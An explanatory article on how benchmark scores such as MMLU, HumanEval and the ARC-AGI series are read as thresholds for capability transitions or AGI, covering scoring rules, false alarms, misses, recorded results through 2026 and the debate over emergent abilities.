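# Can Benchmark Scores Mark Transitions in AI Capability?

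## What is a benchmark threshold, and what is it supposed to mark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming exercises or visual puzzles. Most benchmarks combine a system's results into an aggregate score, a single number that is usually the share of tasks solved. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a recorded discussion at Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, one speaker says such tests will stay important because people want a description of what a system can do and a quick comparison when a new model comes out.

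Many people pick a score as a threshold and read any result above it as the sign of a transition, a claimed change in what AI can do. The change might be the arrival of expert-level knowledge, a dangerous skill, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human intellect. Whether this reading is sound depends first on what the score counts, which differs considerably from test to test.

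### From tasks to one number

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe how students gathered 15,908 questions from freely available sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them make up the test itself. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. The tester shows the model a question, sometimes after a few solved examples. The model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, averaged 43.9%. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, about the same as guessing.

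*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already contains solutions to many published exercises. Each answer is run against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which give the program an input and check whether its output is correct. Answers are tested this way rather than compared with the text of a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job.

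A language model can produce a different program each time it tries, so the score also depends on how many tries count. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the unit tests. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the pile are all failures. Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to draw five programs from ten, and 21 of those draws contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.) The benchmark score is the average over all 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8%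 of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Anyone who had drawn a line at 50% would have found the same model on both sides of it.

The third test grew out of a complaint about the other kind. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as desired. Intelligence, on his definition, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the foundation that now runs the tests, contains a miniature example with numbers in place of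 colours:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 <br> 0 0 | 1 1 <br> 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 <br> 4 0 | 4 4 <br> 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 <br> 6 0 | 6 6 <br> 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 <br> 0 8 | ? |

The single coloured cell fills the grid, so the answer is a square of four 8s. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each has its own rule. Under the rules in *ARC AGI 2*, the official code repository, the solver has two trials per test grid and earns credit only by getting the grid's size and every cell right.

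Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, need only one rule, such as "objects fall down". *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) keeps the format, but its puzzles combine several rules, have steps that each depend on the result of the previous one, or use a rule whose application depends on some feature of the grid. People in the paper's trials took 2.7 minutes per task on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces this format with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The solver gets no instructions or stated goal and has to find out by acting what the game is and how to win it.

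The score also means something different in ARC-AGI-3, where each completed level earns (human actions ÷ model actions)². The human figure is a human baseline, the human result with which the model's is compared, and here it comes from people who had never seen the game. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 100, the level earns 1%. Later levels weigh more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. A system could therefore finish every level of every game and still score 25% by taking twice as many actions as people, whereas 25% on ARC-AGI-1 would mean that three in four puzzles were unsolved.

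In all versions the organisers hold some tasks back.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 demonstration games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can study the public tasks. The organisers use the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. Because these models run on their makers' computers, the organisers have to send the tasks out, and the tasks could leak. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in *ARC Prize 2025*. The private set decides the prize competitions, and for ARC-AGI-3 only a very limited number of partners receive it. An "ARC score" is incomplete without the name of the set, much as a HumanEval score is incomplete without its k.

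### Who draws the lines

The best-known threshold on ARC is a condition for winning a prize. The foundation offered a grand prize for a score of 85% in its 2024 and 2025 competitions, and its 2026 paper reports that the "85% grand prize threshold remained unclaimed across both competition years". People who quote the threshold often leave out its conditions. The score must be on the private set, and the winner must publish the solution. The highest-scoring team of 2024 did not publish its code and was therefore ineligible. According to Chollet and colleagues, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 late that year, at an estimated $20,000 per task. That score did not win the prize. Forecasters also use the threshold independently of the prize, as in Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), a question on a site where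 users assign dates and probabilities to future events.

Another question on the same site is far more influential in public debate. One stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows forecasts from 1,741 people, and two of the question's conditions are benchmark scores. Their text appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site that uses the same criteria. The system needs "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy across all tasks" on MMLU. It also needs "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0% on interview-level problems" on APPS, a large collection of programming problems that call for whole programs. "Top-1" means that only one answer per problem counts.

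Besides reaching these scores, the same system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with it and with people and try to identify the machine. It must also be able to assemble a model car from instructions. A bundle of specialised systems does not qualify. The question therefore treats the scores as necessary for general AI but far from sufficient.

The wording has also changed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from March 2026, requires a 90% mean but no longer requires at least 75% in every subject. A system that scored 95% in 54 of MMLU's subjects and 0% in the other three would have a mean of exactly 90%. It would pass under the newer text but fail under what is apparently the older one.

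Claims that a model has overtaken people use a different kind of threshold, a human score. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report a score of 34.5% for untrained workers on a crowdsourcing site and estimate 89.8% for experts, partly by educated guess. A developer that announces a model above expert level on MMLU is relying on the 89.8% estimate. GPT-3 had already passed the untrained workers' score in the paper that introduced the test, and nobody took this for a turning point.

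The people who build a test sometimes interpret its thresholds differently from others. In its report on the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the news site Semafor said that, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the test would warn when true AGI arrives. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation says there that it had made clear at launch that reaching the ceiling would not prove AGI. It may have, but a reader who had seen only Semafor's report would have taken the result as the promised warning.

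### Four kinds of transition

Part of the trouble is that "transition" covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

One is a jump with scale, a sudden gain as developers build larger models of the same design. An early example comes from MMLU. The versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) all scored within a point or so of chance, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. The comparison included no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how abrupt the rise was. Chen and colleagues found that HumanEval scores instead rose smoothly with model size.

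A change in the pace of progress shows up when scores are plotted against time rather than model size. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up their basic language models more than ten-thousandfold. Within the following year, it rose to 53.5% and then 88%. Chollet and colleagues attribute the faster gains to a change in method, with new systems adapting to each puzzle while working on it. Identifying this kind of transition requires a series of dated results under comparable conditions, because a single score cannot show that the rate of improvement has changed.

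A human-level threshold is simpler to define, if one specifies which humans and under what conditions. The Turing test used to be the obvious threshold of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. The article contrasts this result with leading models' tendency to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Five minutes of small talk and two hours with a hostile judge set different thresholds, though both are called the Turing test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) splits general intelligence into ten equally weighted cognitive components, including general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, in an effort to avoid depending on any single comparison of this kind.

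A threshold may also be meant to mark the point at which a system becomes useful or dangerous in practice, which is what employers and governments mostly care about. That point depends on matters outside the test, such as cost and what happens when the system is wrong. The Codex experiments show how wide the gap between a test score and practical usefulness can be. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, produced at least one working program in a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems. But a programmer usually has no ready-made unit tests to identify the working program. When the team used the model's own probabilities to choose one of the same hundred programs, the chosen program worked for 44.5% of the problems.

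These four can easily occur separately. In 2020, GPT-3 showed a jump on MMLU and beat the crowd workers, but it scored close to chance on law and moral questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues found no subject in which it excelled. Anyone who says that a score "marks a transition" should specify which of the four they mean, because each needs different evidence.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

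A benchmark threshold works like a diagnostic test in medicine. The condition being tested for is the transition, which nobody can observe directly at the time of testing, and the test is positive when a score reaches the threshold. The result can be a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative.

| | The transition has happened | It has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches the line | Hit | False alarm |
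| Score stays below the line | Miss | Correct silence |

The foundation says in its 2026 paper that ARC-AGI-1 was the only test at the time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models, systems that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The case for this is fairly good. Scores had barely moved through years of rapid growth in model size, and language models without the reasoning step still did poorly on the test in March 2026. But the test's own makers reached this judgement after the event, and they based it more on the change in how fast scores were rising than on any threshold. A threshold of 85% would have flagged the o3 preview but not a version OpenAI later released to the public, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

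False alarms arise when a system can reach the score without the ability. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private set. Chollet and colleagues note that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying enormous numbers of small programs until one fitted the demonstrations. They concluded that brute computing power might solve nearly half the test without much abstraction. HumanEval marked some wrong code as correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) re-marked models' programs with many more unit tests, and scores fell by up to 19.3% when models had one attempt at each problem and up to 28.9% when they had a hundred. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule in a form it can reuse on closely related puzzles.

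Misses, where a model has an ability but doesn't show it under the test conditions, may get less attention because nothing happens when they occur. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness (the software that sets a model's tools, memory and input format) and 99.9% in another that preserved more of its earlier reasoning between moves. With a threshold of 85%, the model would fall short in the first harness and pass in the second. Which result is wrong depends on whether the threshold is supposed to mark a transition in the model alone or in the model with its usual harness.

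How a threshold is read determines which errors it can tolerate. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a one-way reading in which failing ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system is not AGI, but passing does not show that it is. This reading allows any number of false alarms (systems that pass without being AGI) but not a single miss (an AGI that fails). The reading that Semafor reported, in which crossing the threshold signals AGI, also requires few false alarms. A safety alarm is closer to the one-way case, since missing a danger usually does more harm than investigating needlessly. Lowering the threshold catches more real transitions but also produces more false alarms.

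Even low error rates do not settle what a crossing means, because the answer also depends on how likely the transition was beforehand. If H is the hit rate (the share of real transitions that the threshold catches), F the false-alarm rate and p the prior probability of the transition, then Bayes' rule gives

P(transition, given a crossing) = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

If a threshold has H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 (illustrative values), a crossing raises the probability of a transition from 50% to 90%, or from 10% to only 50%. Two observers with different prior expectations can therefore see the same score, agree about the quality of the test, and still reasonably disagree about whether the transition has happened.

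To call a threshold reliable, we need to know H and F at least roughly, and a well-made test is not enough for that. The transition needs a definition that does not depend on the score, because otherwise every crossing would automatically count as a hit. AGI has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can outperform an educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks and still score near the bottom on the novel reasoning that ARC isolates, so crossing a threshold on MMLU could be a hit under one definition and a false alarm under Chollet's. Evaluators also need to fix the threshold score, the set of tasks, the number of attempts and the harness in advance.

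A threshold is meaningful only if the score is steady enough. If a benchmark's 120 tasks are independent draws of similar difficulty, a system with a true success rate of 85% will score between about 79% and 91% in 19 runs out of 20. For a system with a true success rate of 90% on MMLU's 14,079 questions, the same calculation gives a margin of half a percentage point in either direction.

The hardest requirement to meet is a track record. Doctors can check a blood test against thousands of patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed, but AI has had only a handful of transitions that most observers would accept as real. A threshold that had caught three out of three could still be unreliable, because one with a true hit rate of just 37% would do that by luck about one time in twenty.

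## What happened when earlier thresholds were crossed?

### MMLU and HumanEval

Scores on MMLU rose faster than forecasters expected. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters, who expected the best score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% a year later, and in December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, using a more elaborate prompting method than usual. Google called it the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU.

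That claim rested on Gemini Ultra beating the partly guessed expert score of 89.8% by 0.2 points, less than the test's half-point margin of error. The model was also uneven in related subjects, scoring 53.2% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 74.4% on HumanEval in Google's own report. Its MMLU score met one condition in Metaculus' question on general AI, a 90% mean on that test, but brought the conditions involving a two-hour Turing test and a model car no closer to being met.

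Nothing in particular seems to have happened at 90%. The models' exam knowledge had been growing for three years, and the last few points continued that growth.

HumanEval never had an official threshold. Scores rose from 28.8% for Codex in 2021 to 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4o in May 2024, a score many readers would take to mean that the model can program. SWE-bench Verified, a harder test released in August 2024, consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and the text of the report or request, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best publicly available harness.

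The difference arises because HumanEval's problems state exactly what a short function should do, and the function depends on nothing else. In a real project, the programmer first has to find the relevant lines among many files, often from a vague complaint, and then change them without breaking anything else. GPT-4o's 90% was good evidence that it could write short functions from exact specifications, but it would have failed about two times in three at maintaining software unaided.

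### Five slow years on ARC-AGI-1

While scores on the other two tests climbed, language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Higher scores in those years, up to about 34%, came from programs built for the puzzles. When ARC Prize opened its first competition in June 2024, it argued that progress towards AGI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas.

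OpenAI's o3-preview broke the pattern in December 2024, scoring 75.7% on the semi-private set within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Some observers took this as the arrival of AGI, but Chollet disagreed. He wrote at the time that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and he predicted that it might score below 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing.

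He correctly predicted that the score would fall, but it fell further than he expected. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. It was a different system from the preview and used far less computing power, so the two results don't measure the fall exactly. They do show that a model could solve at least half of the old puzzles and almost none of the new ones, although ordinary people could solve both kinds.

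But o3-preview also improved at programming. OpenAI reported that it solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o four months earlier. ARC Prize (2025), reviewing that year's competition, lists later successes by reasoning systems, including a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score on the problems of a world programming final. These results are the best evidence that the jump on ARC-AGI-1 reflected a real change in capability, because they came from outside that test and mostly after it.

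### ARC-AGI-2, from 3.0% to 92.5%

Chollet and colleagues designed the second version so that nobody could prepare for any of its tasks in advance, but AI systems made substantial progress on it in less than a year. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq scored higher by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. This raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to about $30.

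Teams in the prize competition had to spend much less, and the best scored 24% at $0.20 per task. From these results, ARC Prize concluded that accuracy on such puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, while solving them efficiently still required new ideas. It was soon proved right about accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, just under the 85% required for the grand prize, though outside the competition and its conditions. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

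This rise is harder to interpret. No single model made a leap comparable to o3-preview's, and a new release or a better loop raised the score every few months. ARC Prize also believed that training on similar public puzzles was helping models, though it could not estimate how much. The clearest evidence against reading 92.5% as human-level reasoning was the same model's result that day on the next version of the test.

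### ARC-AGI-3 in six months

When the third version came out in March 2026, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize later disclosed that it had also thought even a model that could finish the games would probably need many more actions than a person.

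When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing, using AI tools to help compare each model's stated reasoning with a correct strategy for the game. The most common failure was noticing what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target picture. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

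One recording shows a small false alarm. Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered.

The scores then rose quickly. All of these come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer:

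| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | about 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model that ARC Prize verified as finishing a whole ARC-AGI-3 game. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto describes the model's 7.8% score as both very good and very bad, because it was about 18 times GPT-5.5's score but still far below what people manage. He relays ARC Prize's finding that the model almost always worked out how a game functioned and lost later, when it had to turn this understanding into a long plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture,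 a long-standing problem in mathematics. It attributes much of the low score to the harness.

Two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had beaten five public games that no model had beaten before. Alberto had guessed that reaching 50% would no longer depend on a more intelligent model but on better supporting software. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September with the standard harness, so a better model was enough, but it scored 99.9% with another harness, which shows that the software mattered too.

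Contrary to the foundation's expectation, Astra also needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline when it used the harness that gave the higher score. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all-or-nothing, in that a leading model plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game. The recordings show that Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, listing coordinates, the rules it had inferred and its next moves in order, whereas earlier models had drifted from one theory to another.

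A system can be efficient in actions but expensive to run. Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

By November, several models had scored at or near 100% on this version. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not identify the harness, but it includes Astra at 99.95%, so these scores are probably comparable to Astra's higher result rather than to the 62.7%.

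### A real change, or one more test?

The argument that ARC-AGI-1 detected a real change in AI capability is based on timing. MMLU and HumanEval scores had risen as language models grew, but ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped only when reasoning systems arrived. In the same months, these systems pulled ahead in mathematics and programming. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed the change in December 2024, because the best models were already near the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize considers reasoning systems as important an invention as language models.

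One objection is that a score this high does not require such a system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, almost the same as o3-preview's lower score. The two results are not equivalent, because the public tasks are easier to prepare for than the semi-private ones. Still, Cognizant's model reached its score without being able to hold a conversation or fix a program. It solved about 17% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2. A network with 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2025 competition.

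The 76% score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 was informative because a general-purpose model achieved it, after years in which such models could not. The same score from a program designed around the puzzles is little evidence of ability at anything else, so a threshold that specifies only the score would not have distinguished the two cases.

The other objection is that each success merely led to a harder test, on which the successful models failed again. ARC Prize's own list supports this, since many models that do very well on the first two versions still do badly on the third:

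| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 August | 87.5% | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

All four models score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the threshold once required for the grand prize. If that threshold had marked a general ability to solve new problems, these models should have scored more than a few per cent on games that untrained people can finish. Some of the shortfall may come from the harness, as OpenAI argued for its own model, but only a very large correction would close gaps of this size.

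ARC Prize does not regard its harder tests as a retreat. It quotes Chollet's criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this criterion, each new version is part of the measurement because it tests whether such tasks still exist, and all three times so far they have. The criterion is awkward for anyone who wants a threshold, because no score on any one version can satisfy it. Only a failed search for the next version could, and that might also mean the designers had run out of ideas.

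Finding tests that stay difficult for AI models has been getting harder. It took five years for a general model to score 75% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Deep Think reached 84.6% eleven months later. Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Part of the speed-up must come from developers paying more attention to ARC, since hardly any large developer was working on it in 2020, and by 2025 four were reporting ARC scores with their new models. But more effort alone doesn't explain why that effort now succeeds so quickly on a format that models did poorly on a few months earlier.

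TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions plans for a new version of the benchmark every year up to the fifth. Alberto wrote in July that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun. In September ARC Prize was more tentative, saying it was exploring how to test open-ended invention and AI systems that improve themselves. Its list of results in late November still had no column for a fourth version. If AI systems again start near zero on tasks that people find easy, Chollet's gap will remain. If the designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, that would be stronger evidence for AGI than any of the scores so far.

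### Did any of these scores show AGI?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". At the press conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, saying that people looking back for the moment when AGI was created would settle on about this time. He added, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the remark along with considerable doubt from outside researchers.

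ARC Prize accepted the score but not the conclusion that Astra was AGI. It called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's main reason is that the games are narrow. Unlike most of ordinary life, they have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always has the same effect.

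This fits Chollet's prediction at the launch, which was about progress towards AGI rather than its arrival. But if the fastest rise in the series' history is not a sign of AGI, it is hard to see which score on ARC-AGI-3 could have been one.

Astra's other results are inconclusive. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but completed only 41.4% of the tasks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several tests, it scored 61.2, compared with its predecessor's 60.9. Live Science reports that Astra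 did worse than its predecessor on independent tests of customer service and scientific programming.

A flat average can hide a large gain in one ability, particularly if results on some of the tests are already close to the maximum score. But it is evidence against a broad jump in all abilities at once, which is roughly what we would expect from the arrival of AGI.

The argument began well before Astra. In an essay in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Codex team) argued that AGI had already arrived, citing success on the Turing test as part of the evidence. They also argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. This is a fair reply to critics who treat one silly mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

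In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the essay changes the definition of AGI. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on well-known tests is poor evidence of this because developers can train for the tests. They point out that earlier chatbots passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

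Their deeper objection is that the same answers can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do this even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, language models' ratings of which news sources were reliable often matched people's. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models produced confident verdicts, a difference that would not show up in a count of matching answers.

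Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. The studies of how much office work AI could automate date from 2023, before reasoning systems existed. The evidence also includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on costs and on how fast firms adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do, so a very capable system that few firms had learned to use would produce the same figure.

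The complaint about familiar tests applies much more to MMLU than to ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to the player. Chollet built the series to test the flexibility that the three critics ask for. The recordings are more useful here than the scores. Opus 4.7 won a level with a false theory, so it gave the right output for the wrong reason, as the critics warn. Astra's notes contain the actual rules of the games, which is at least some evidence about how it chose its moves. A critic could reply that the games are too limited for this to count as general intelligence, and ARC Prize says much the same.

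The remaining dispute is mostly about how to define AGI, so researchers can accept every score in this record and still disagree about whether it has been reached. Chen considers human-like performance over a broad range sufficient, and on that view Astra only adds to a case that was already made. Quattrociocchi and colleagues require reliable behaviour in open-ended situations, which none of these tests measures. Chollet's criterion is met only when people can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI.

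The grades below therefore depend on what people took each score to mean. None of the crossings compares different sizes of the same design, so this section has no examples of jumps with scale.

| Crossing | Faster progress | Human level or AGI | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 90.0%, Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Not claimed | False alarm. The lead over experts was within the margin of error, and the model was weak in competition mathematics | Not claimed |
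| HumanEval: 90.2%, GPT-4o, May 2024 | Not claimed | Unclear. The test has no agreed human baseline | False alarm for unaided software work, with 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| ARC-AGI-1: 75.7% and 87.5%, o3-preview, December 2024 | Hit. Reasoning systems also advanced quickly in mathematics and programming | False alarm. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | Unclear. Programming improved greatly, but the cost was very high |
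| ARC-AGI-2: 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026, and 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Unclear. Scores rose over many releases, with some help from similar training puzzles | False alarm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not claimed |
| ARC-AGI-3: 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear. The gain was very large here and almost nil on a broad index | Unclear. Astra matched people's efficiency in another harness, and AGI has no agreed definition | Unclear. Results on work-like tests went both ways |

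## Does a sudden jump in score show a sudden change in ability?

On MMLU, only the largest version of GPT-3 did clearly better than guessing, and researchers soon found similar jumps on other tests. If abilities appear this suddenly, a score that jumps past a threshold may well mark a transition. But the jump could also come from how the test is scored, while the model itself improves steadily.

### The claim of emergent abilities

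*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near the level of guessing and then turns sharply upwards. Anyone who had seen only the flat part would have expected the next model to fail too. The claim worries people who study AI risk because a dangerous ability could appear in the same way.

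Adding three-digit numbers is a typical case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance when it was enlarged from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the design changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

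Wei and colleagues recognize that an ability can appear at different sizes in different models. They list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

They also anticipated the main objection, that a test can hide gradual progress if it gives credit only for a perfect answer. On six tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answers, and this improved even among small models that scored close to chance. They considered all-or-nothing scoring at best a partial explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single choice.

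### When every step has to be right

The objection became much more precise a year later, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put it into a formula. Suppose an answer takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The probability of a perfect answer is then

accuracy = p × p × … × p = p^L

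With ten steps, the results look like this:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last column rises sharply. Raising the success rate per step by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when that rate is 50%, but almost 4 points when it is 90%.

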